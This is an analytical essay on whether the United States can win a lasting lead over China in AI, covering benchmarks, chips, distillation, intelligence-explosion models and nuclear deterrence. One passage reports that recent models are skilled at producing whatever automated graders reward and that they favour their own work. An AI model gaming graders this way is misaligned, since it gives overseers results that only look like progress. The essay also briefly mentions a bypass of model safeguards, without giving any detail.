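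CAISI also reported in May that the American lead was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that the private testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has less reason to favor American companies. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested how well models can attack computer systems, and found that open-weight models lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025 and by four to seven months in mid-2026. The two agencies tested different abilities, so the American lead could have grown in one and shrunk in the other.

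### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights within two weeks. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-R1. On the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5, on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

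Outside results looked almost as good at first. K3 became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's ranking for web page design, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, third in the world.

Many people compared the launch to R1's. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that David Sacks took the launch as a reason not to slow American companies with excessive regulation. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, thought the launch could make investors rethink their assumptions if businesses chose free Chinese models over expensive American ones. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* states that the model's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

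K3 did less well on tests in areas that Moonshot had left out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two of them. The agencies gave K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to build attacks. K3 never built the most serious kind, which makes the target run the attacker's own code, while the strongest American models built one for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

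K3 also did badly at hard mathematics. The Decoder reported that it solved about 39% of the most difficult problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, where some American models scored close to 90%.

Scaling01, a blogger who tracks model releases, worked out K3's lag on several measures. The table adds the Arena result.

| Measure | What it covers | How far K3 was behind |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, web pages | Votes on the look and function of pages | Not behind; it came first |
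| Artificial Analysis index | Mostly coding and office-style tasks | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| ECI, preliminary estimate | Many tests, weighted by difficulty | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | More than 7 months |
| Forecast of when Moonshot will match Mythos Preview | General ability | About 8.6 months |

The last row, unlike the others, is a forecast. Most estimates measure how long ago the leaders were only as good as K3, which is a matter of record. Scaling01 also estimated when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026. Moonshot's own trend pointed to late December 2026, and the trend for Chinese models in general pointed to March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview came out. These forecasts are much less certain because they assume that everyone will go on improving at the same pace.

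Thezvi's median guess was that K3 was six months behind overall. He also reported that K3's preliminary ECI score fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. The launch felt like a sudden leap mainly because people looked first at the tests on which K3 did best.

### Why the measures disagree

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. Of Moonshot's 35 tests, 24 dealt with images or with carrying out tasks as an agent, and none with computer attacks. Coding and agent tasks also make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Scaling01 seems right that the index is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. A company choosing an AI model to build its website has little use for FrontierMath scores, but K3's place in the web-page ranking would have badly misled a government worried about hacking.

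Old tests make leads look small because the models already solve most of the problems. Suppose one model's odds of solving a problem are ten times another's. If the weaker model solves half the problems on a hard test, the stronger one solves 91%. On an easy test where the weaker model solves 90%, the stronger one solves 99%. The same lead appears as 41 percentage points on the hard test and nine on the easy one. Tests usually become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

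In CAISI's results, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview varied widely by test. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of advanced school mathematics problems, against 99.5% for Mythos Preview. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7%, against 80.1% for Mythos Preview.

Keeping that test private may have mattered as much as making it hard, because developers can train on published questions or very similar ones. In an analysis described in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be tailoring their models to the public tests without meaning to. This is not unique to China, since many AI companies buy training data for whichever tests they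 are behind on, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. K3 is also a partial exception to Tveit Ihle's pattern, as Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked it second, behind Fable 5, on a fully private test of office work.

On that same test, K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Its price per token was less than a third of Fable 5's, but it used a lot of tokens. Other Chinese models are cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those prices, a customer could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the cost of one Opus run. A ranking that ignores cost can therefore overstate the practical value of a slow, expensive model and understate that of a cheap one.

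Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its limited release. Scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back even stronger models in July, partly because they do more safety testing and partly because they were unsure what the government would allow. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but if they test less and release sooner, the American lead is larger than it appears from released models.

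By the end of November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Artificial Analysis had revised its index since Moonshot's earlier score of 57, so the two Moonshot scores are not comparable. The original K3 now scores 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3 (Max)*), which means Moonshot had gained three points but was still 18 behind Anthropic.

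Ahmed warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had matched a closed American model within 93 days on another index. Both can be true, because that American model may not have been the best one. Any single figure for the American lead should therefore come with the test, the date and the two models compared.

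### What each country puts in

The United States leads China by much more in money and chips than in models. Private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times higher in the United States than in China, according to The Next Web (2026), and MeriTalk reports that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers and the think tank MacroPolo's 2022 count of leading researchers are older but still useful for comparison. The figure for Chinese chips comes from a plan that Bloomberg reported in 2025.

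| Input | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Capital spending by big technology companies | About $410 billion in 2025 by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | About $53 billion over three years by Alibaba |
| Computing power in known AI supercomputers, 2025 | About 75% of the world total | About 15% |
| AI chips | Several million a year from Nvidia, mostly made in Taiwan | About 600,000 of Huawei's main chip planned for 2026 |
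| Data centres | 5,427 | Less than a tenth as many |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | About 4,400 terawatt-hours | About 10,000 terawatt-hours |
| Where leading AI researchers worked, 2022 | 42% | 28% |

Some of these comparisons overstate the American lead. Data centres vary enormously in size, so the number of buildings is a poor measure of computing power. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* notes that Chinese state funds complicate the investment figures. But based on Stanford's estimate, Chinese government funds invested an average of less than $8 billion a year in AI firms up to 2023, so state money would have had to grow many times over to close the gap.

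China's advantages are in electricity and people. Power shortages can delay an American data centre for years, whereas China has enough power for many more data centres than it has chips to fill. Nearly half of the leading researchers MacroPolo counted took their first degree in China, and many of them then worked in America. But the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, The Next Web reports. China also files 69.7% of the world's AI patents, although later patents cite American ones more often.

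The United States invested 23 times as much as China but is only about half a year ahead, partly because much American spending goes on serving customers or on data centres that will train later models. A company that follows also needs less money because it can avoid the experiments that failed for others.

### What export controls have done

The effect of chip export controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them. Critics can point out that Chinese models stayed within 14 months of the leaders throughout and came closer on several measures, though supporters can answer that those models might have caught up if their developers had had Nvidia's best chips. Hindustan Times reported that, before GLM-5.2 came out, Chinese developers themselves doubted their models could surpass American ones before 2030.

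The controls probably do more to limit how widely a Chinese company can use a good model than to stop it from training one. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 closely linked high-end chips. R&D World's *China’s Kimi K3 comes close to Fable benchmarks* reports running into usage limits when testing the model on a scientific task soon after launch, which suggests that Moonshot was short of computing power. Such a shortage forces a company to choose between serving customers, running experiments and training its next model. It would matter even more if researchers needed thousands of copies of a model working at once.

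Chips have also reached China despite the rules. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Sankar's suspicion about Singapore was therefore broadly reasonable, though the wide range shows how little outsiders know about the scale of smuggling.

Renting Nvidia chips was legal and easier than smuggling them. A Chinese company could train a model on chips in a Southeast Asian data centre without importing them. Tables like the one above therefore understate the compute available to Chinese companies, because they count chips by location. The Commerce Department's rules of 16 November 2026 aim to end such renting. Ahmed lists the controls among the pressures on Chinese developers, along with Chinese chips that are still maturing and an American crackdown on distillation.

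In December 2025, President Trump loosened the controls by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its newest, in return for a quarter of the revenue. But Beijing's own limits on buying the chip have apparently left little effect to measure, so the decision offers little evidence of what happens when China can buy good American chips.

### How followers catch up

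The simplest way to catch up is to read what others publish. Rivals can learn from a research paper which methods worked and often which ones failed, and a competent team can try the successful ones within weeks. Chinese companies now share at least as much research as they take from others. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains how Moonshot's engineers got a model to split a job among several agents working at the same time, which made the work up to 4.5 times faster. The leading American companies publish less about their best models than they used to.

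Moonshot also released K2.5's weights, which save a follower even more work. A company that downloads a finished model can skip the most expensive stage of training and spend its money improving the model for a particular purpose. The American company Cursor built its coding model this way from a Chinese one. Open weights can bring a weak company close to the best open model, but it has to add something of its own to pass the leaders.

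Distillation lets a follower copy skills from a model whose weights are secret. The follower opens accounts with the leading company and sends large numbers of questions on the skills it wants to copy. It throws out the poor answers and trains its own model on the rest. It can also ask the stronger model to grade its own model's answers, which takes fewer words and is harder to detect.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures come from Anthropic's own records, and the company has an interest in tighter rules for its Chinese competitors. Still, they are much firmer evidence than Sankar had when he accused DeepSeek of theft.

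How much distillation helps is less certain. Thezvi thinks K3 clearly learned from Claude, but that this explains only part of its ability and its size explains much of the rest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so uneven. A distilled model learns only what the original model demonstrates. Anthropic's public models refuse many requests to build computer attacks, so Moonshot would have had few good examples to collect. Rivals also can't distill a company's best model if the company keeps it private, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos.

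Employees know things that never appear in a paper, such as which settings make a large training run fail. China has needed less of this knowledge from abroad than many Americans assume. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the people credited on DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China, and that about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

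Outright theft could close a gap faster than any of these. A spy who copied a leading model's weights would have the finished model at once, but wouldn't know how to make the next one. The known cases fall short of this. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was setting up a business in China.

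Finally, a follower benefits from knowing that something is possible. OpenAI showed the first version of its o1 reasoning model in September 2024. It hid the model's full reasoning from users and did not publish the training method, but it revealed that a model could improve greatly by learning to think for longer before answering. Other laboratories then knew which line of research was worth funding. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, whose training method was simple enough to describe in a sentence or two.

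DeepSeek copied OpenAI's breakthrough quickly, but by Epoch AI's measure R1 didn't quite catch up with the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. R1 scored 139.3 on the ECI and o1 scored 142.7. Epoch AI found that leading models improved by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared, so the gap was equal to about three months of progress. OpenAI had also already announced o3 when R1 came out.

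### Leads that lasted decades

Some technological leads have lasted much longer. The F-117, the first stealth aircraft, entered American service in 1983. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, followed in about 2017. The Chinese had known for almost 30 years that such aircraft were possible, and the physics behind them came largely from a 1962 Soviet paper that anyone could read. They still had to learn to make the engines, coatings and precisely shaped surfaces, and to test them in the air.

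The machines that print the most advanced chips have been even harder to copy. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them. Inside each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 drops of molten tin per second to produce extreme ultraviolet light, and extraordinarily smooth mirrors direct it onto the chip. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen, some of them former ASML employees, had built a prototype, but it had not yet produced a working chip.

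AI models are easier to copy than chipmaking machines because they are software. A developer can download a rival's model or question it over the internet, and then test an improvement the same day. A company can't learn how to polish the mirrors in ASML's machines that way, and it would also need hundreds of specialised suppliers whose skills took years to develop.

The two kinds of lead are connected, since the lack of ASML's best machines is one of the main reasons China makes so few advanced chips. If progress in AI depended almost entirely on compute, the American lead in models could grow much longer. So far, shared ideas and copied answers have made up for a good deal of the missing hardware.

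## Could the first country to build far more capable AI gain lasting dominance?

A half-year lead in AI could bring lasting dominance only under demanding conditions. AI would have to greatly speed up its own development, and the leading country would have to use the resulting lead against its rivals before their AI development sped up in the same way.

### The argument for a single winner

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design an even better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. That machine could then design a better one, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the effect on a race would depend on how long the explosion took. Competing projects usually reach the same technology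 a few months to a few years apart. If the explosion took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the next one started, and could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in a series of essays. Combined with Dario Amodei's proposal that year for an "entente" of democracies, the argument has five steps:

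1. AI takes over AI research. In Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that a leading company could soon run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, where it then employed a few hundred.
2. Progress feeds on itself. The automated researchers find more efficient algorithms, so the same chips can run more and better researchers. Work that would take people a decade, roughly a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, might take a year or less.
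3. A lead of months becomes a vast gap. The leader reaches superintelligence while its rival is still working at close to human speed.
4. The gap becomes control. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expects the leader to pack a century of military progress into less than a decade, and growth of tens of percent a year to do the same for its economy.
5. The leader uses its control to stop rivals. Amodei hopes that his coalition's mix of shared benefits and superior force would make a temporary lead durable. Aschenbrenner would have the United States impose safety rules on the rest of the world.

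The argument holds only if all five steps happen. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is about 33%. A government could still reasonably worry about a 33% chance.

### What becomes of a seven-month lead

A simple equation shows when a lead of months would grow into something larger. Let A be the capability of a country's best AI, and suppose that it grows like this:

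dA/dt = kA^b

The number k sets the overall pace, and b measures how strongly gains in AI capability speed up further progress. If b = 0, they don't speed it up at all, and capability rises in a straight line. If b = 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, so growth is exponential. If b is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed.

Now suppose that the follower travels exactly the same path τ months later. Solving the equation gives the leader's capability divided by the follower's:

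- If b is below 1, the ratio is (t / (t − τ))^(1/(1−b)), where t is the time since the leader started from almost nothing.
- If b = 1, the ratio is 2^(τ/D), where D is the time capability takes to double.
- If b is above 1, the ratio is (1 + τ / (t* − t))^(1/(b−1)), where t* is the moment at which the equation makes capability infinite.

The table uses a lag of seven months, the average for Chinese models between 2023 and 2025, and an assumed doubling time of four months for the exponential case.

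| Value of b | How capability grows | Leader's capability divided by the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ever more slowly in percentage terms | 4 after 14 months, 1.2 after 70 months, 1.1 after 140 months |
| 1 | Doubling every four months | 3.4 at all times |
| 2 | Ever faster, towards infinity | 2 with seven months to go, 8 with one month to go, 31 with one week to go |

A fixed lead therefore fades if b is below 1, stays the same in proportion if b equals 1, and becomes overwhelming only if b is above 1. Nobody expects real capability to become infinite, so the equation would stop being accurate before t*, but the leader might be far ahead by then.

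There is also no agreed unit for A. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) illustrates the difficulty with chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If a program gains the same number of rating points each year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, because ratings are logarithms of the odds of winning. A ratio of 3.4 on one reasonable scale could therefore be much smaller or larger on another.

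It is safer to measure a lead in time. If automation made research ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the old speed. Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. Research would have to run about 34 times as fast for a seven-month lead to equal 20 years of progress at the old speed. Aschenbrenner mostly has in mind a lead of one to three years, for which a tenfold speed-up would be roughly enough, though he thinks a few months could be enough if the intelligence explosion were very rapid.

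### Would progress accelerate or fizzle out?

Better AI supplies more research labour, but good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. The value of b depends on which effect is stronger. Ord sets out a version of a standard economic model in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In that model:

b = 1 + λ − β

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help. It equals 1 if twice as many researchers achieve twice as much, and is lower if they get in each other's way. The other term, β, measures how quickly ideas run out. Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β.

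Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, estimated in 2025 how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if this number is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Their estimate ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. This leans towards acceleration, but it is also quite compatible with a surge in progress that soon fades. Aschenbrenner reads the evidence the same way and adds that a jump from hundreds of researchers to hundreds of millions would speed up progress a lot, even if it later slowed.

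The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* counts among the best sceptical work. He cites studies of how research gets harder. Chipmakers, for example, needed more than 18 times as many researchers to double chip density in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, in chess for instance. Ord's point about chess ratings weakens this argument, because the same gains look exponential on a different scale. The chip evidence is harder to dismiss, but chipmakers relied on human researchers, whose numbers did not grow automatically when chips improved.

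Ord's main contribution is a proof that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if each round of improvement keeps getting shorter, fast enough for the rounds' total length to stay finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, imagining digital researchers who run on the computers they are improving. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But real rounds probably have a minimum length. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but improving how developers train the model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades.

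This makes the most extreme kind of explosion unlikely, but there could still be a period of very fast growth. Ord warns that self-improving AI would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He thinks a plausible path is that growth accelerates, then becomes fast but exponential, then reaches a ceiling.

The ceiling matters a great deal for the follower. Suppose capability doubles every four months before the acceleration and every month once it starts, then stops growing at 1,024 times its level when the acceleration began. Suppose also that the follower goes through the same stages seven months later.

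| Months since the leader's acceleration began | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 7 | 128 | 1 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8 | 128 |
| 14 | 1,024 | 128 | 8 |
| 17 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

The leader is at least 16 times as capable as the follower for ten months, then loses its whole advantage. A higher ceiling on capability would make the advantage last longer. But as long as there is a ceiling, an explosion in capability gives the leader only temporary superiority, unless it acts against the follower before the follower catches up.

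The kind of explosion also affects who could share in it. In March 2025 Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished improvements in AI software from improvements in chip design and chip production. Better software could speed up further software improvements inside a single company, using chips it already owns, and so concentrate power there. An explosion that also relied on new chips and factories would start more slowly and involve many countries and industries. China would be well placed if the contest depended on building factories and power stations.

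### AI as an AI researcher in 2026

Aschenbrenner expected an early form of automated researcher in 2026 or 2027, and a tenfold acceleration by 2028. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions that Dubach published on a personal blog, finds the forecasts he attached dates to more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. His forecast of an early automated researcher looks fairly good so far. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. Latent Space's reviewers, who had used the model heavily before the launch, thought it could do an AI engineer's job.

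Claude Fable 5.2 made a similar impression in November. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick judges it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Given one request, Fable worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. Mollick still found important gaps, which were harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models.

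That month, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, missed the key findings and preferred their own work to better work by people. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants, and that is very good at producing whatever an automated grader will score highly. A laboratory that relied on millions of such models as researchers could accumulate many results that only looked like progress.

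These weaknesses matter because the slowest part of a job limits the speed of the whole. If AI did 70% of research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 3.3 times as fast, or ten times as fast if AI did 90%. Aschenbrenner accepts this limit and expects the last tasks to delay full automation by a couple of years.

He thinks the most important obstacle is a shortage of computing power for experiments. A million times as many researchers would have to share the same chips, so he doesn't expect research to go a million times faster. But he thinks they could use the chips at least ten times as efficiently by avoiding bugs, testing ideas on small models and predicting results before running experiments. His friend James Bradbury asked why, if extra researchers help so much, tens of thousands of academics add so little to the progress of leading laboratories. This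 may be because academics have few chips, which would suggest that extra researchers help much less without extra chips.

Evidence from 2026 shows that AI is speeding up AI research, but not that b has passed 1. Ord explains that this would be hard to tell, because growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after would be faster than exponential but could still level off soon afterwards. Whether an explosion continues depends on conditions that nobody can measure from its early stages. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report how long each round of training takes.

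### How copying changes the result

So far the follower has travelled the leader's path on its own. In practice it can copy, and it may also have fewer chips.

China's smaller supply of chips would make the American lead grow even without an explosion. If λ were 0.5, the roughly fivefold American advantage in computing power would make American research about 2.2 times as fast as Chinese research. With b = 1, American capability might double every four months and Chinese capability every nine, so if American capability started at 3.4 times China's, it would reach about 34 times China's in two years.

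Copying, by contrast, narrows the gap. Suppose both sides grow at the same pace, but the follower also closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month by copying. The ratio between them then falls from 3.4 to about 1.3 within a year. Chinese models have stayed several months behind since 2023 despite China's disadvantage in chips, which suggests the two effects have roughly cancelled out.

The gap might not shrink during an explosion. With b = 2, it shrinks only while the share the follower copies each month exceeds the monthly growth rate of its own AI, so fast enough growth would outpace copying. The leader could also prevent distillation by keeping its best model private.

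Theft would still be possible, which complicates the argument that the first country to build superintelligence wins. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that American laboratories were so badly protected that China could steal an automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. It might even finish first by taking fewer precautions. His remedy is to secure the laboratories soon. The law professors Arbel and Tokson think the real limits on self-improving AI will be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, so rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. They may be right about the limits, but the leader could still have a window like the one in the table before rivals caught up.

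### Claude Mythos and the value of a hacking lead

A lead in hacking can be useful almost at once, and Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking alone might shut down older armed forces. In a small real-world example of such a lead, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 so that selected organisations could use it to secure their own software first.

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning software flaws into working attacks. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

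Other American companies caught up quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, and in September *GPT-6 Astra* reported a perfect score on a hacking test called ExploitBench. Chinese developers took longer. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still well behind at building attacks, and forecasters that summer expected Chinese models to catch up eight to eleven months after Mythos Preview's release.

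The lead left time to repair software before similar tools spread, but it didn't give Anthropic control over anyone, or even over what it could sell. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it three days later, after officials learned of a way around those safeguards. Customers got it back on 1 July. No American agency has said that it used Mythos against Chinese networks.

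A lead in hacking also tends to shrink. An attacker who exploits a flaw may reveal it to the victim, and defenders with a similar model can find and fix the same flaws. Mythos was only months ahead of a trend, so the case is poor evidence about superintelligence, but it is better evidence that a lead of a few months isn't always decisive.

### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear weapons?

China has nuclear weapons, so a country that wanted to dominate it by force would have to neutralise them or accept the loss of its own cities. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough to neutralise them. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage launchers, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also allows that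 superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon". It quotes a comparison with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, although the Aztecs had no means of destroying Spanish cities.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that nuclear deterrence would survive one country's lead in AI. To overcome it, he writes, the leading country would need either a strike that destroyed practically all of its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND, 2025).

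A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, lorries, bombers and buried stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of parts must work together in an operation that nobody can rehearse. If AI gave the attacker a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances were independent, the attacker would have a 37% chance of destroying them all. The rival could also add decoys cheaply. A cyberattack on the rival's command system would probably disable its weapons only temporarily.

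Defending against nuclear weapons is no easier. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles and drones. At that rate, about three of 300 nuclear warheads would still get through. A country facing a near-perfect missile shield could also deliver its bombs without missiles. Fearon mentions smuggling them in along drug routes or hiding them on the seabed, and notes that Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo partly because it fears American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, countries could move theirs into large lakes, where enemy submarine hunters can't go.

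Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. The United States still can't safely invade it, because it has a small nuclear arsenal. He writes that before nuclear weapons, a clash between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Now it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

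Fearon's case is convincing for the near future, though it has two weak points. First, some of his countermeasures would take years, and the leading country's window might last only months. But that country would have to build its sensors, drones and interceptors in the same period, while its rival's submarines and mobile launchers already exist. Second, he assumes that a government won't gamble on a plan it can't test, but one that trusted its AI's forecasts too much might.

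Others object that people can't know what something far more intelligent than themselves could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a comparison with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon compares this kind of reasoning to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If superintelligence can do anything, no policy can protect against it, and no government should trust even itself with it. The gorilla comparison is a fair warning against confidence, including confidence that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear arsenal.

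A country could also lose its place in the world without losing a war. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party falls or if China stops being a great power. Nuclear weapons protect well against invasion but much less against decline. If the American economy grew by 30% a year and China's by 5%, the American economy would grow more than eightfold relative to China's within a decade. China would then be far less important, though still safe from conquest. This seems a more plausible route to lopsided power than a disarming strike. But China would have to go without the new technology for about ten years, whereas it now lags by only months.

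Fearon thinks better AI could help a country seize or defend territory that its opponent cares less about. A lead in AI could therefore affect a war over Taiwan, especially if the defender had no time to adapt. The outcome would matter greatly to people in Taiwan, but it would not give the victor control of the other great power.

### No finish line without conquest

If the leading country did nothing with its advantage, its rival would eventually catch up. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the United States could win an AI race permanently only by conquering China, destroying its ability to do AI research and then monitoring it indefinitely, or threatening it with annihilation to force its permanent submission. They argue that officials who mean this by "winning" should tell the public.

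The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. In those four years Moscow tightened its hold on eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin, and rejected an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to stop it building a bomb. President Truman did not do so, and Soviet scientists copied the American design with help from spies in the project.

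The US monopoly on atomic bombs was weaker than it sounds, because the country had only about 50 of them in mid-1948 and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a superintelligence might design a better successor, which a bomb cannot do. But Aschenbrenner himself compares the step from AGI to superintelligence with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, which was about a thousand times as powerful. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955, and that three-year lead did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union either.

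Supporters of a race usually hope for something milder than conquest, such as Amodei's entente. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that this strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's politics. Even setting aside his objections, an offer backed by superior force would be hard to enforce against a country that could still destroy American cities.

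Aschenbrenner takes as his model the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up the bomb. American power helped hold that system together, but the United States negotiated the underlying treaty jointly with the Soviet Union. The treaty dates from 1968, when five countries already had nuclear weapons, and it restrained other countries without limiting the Soviet arsenal.

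## Does the economics of AI produce a single winner?

A country could win an AI race through trade rather than force if customers everywhere came to depend on its companies. Ryan Taylor of Palantir spoke of a "winner take all AI economy", though he meant companies, not countries. Some markets end up with a single winner, for reasons economists understand fairly well.

### How one company captures a market

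Five things can help one company take most of a market:

- **High fixed costs and low running costs.** A railway company spends a fortune on track, after which one more passenger costs it almost nothing. A second company would have to lay its own track and then share the same passengers.
- **Network effects.** Each new user makes the product more valuable to the others. People join Facebook because their friends are there.
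- **Learning from users.** A search company can see which results people click. It uses this to improve its results, which attracts more people.
- **Switching costs.** A firm that has trained its staff on one accounting program will put up with a lot before it changes to another.
- **Control of standards.** A company that owns a format everyone needs can charge its rivals for using it, or shut them out.

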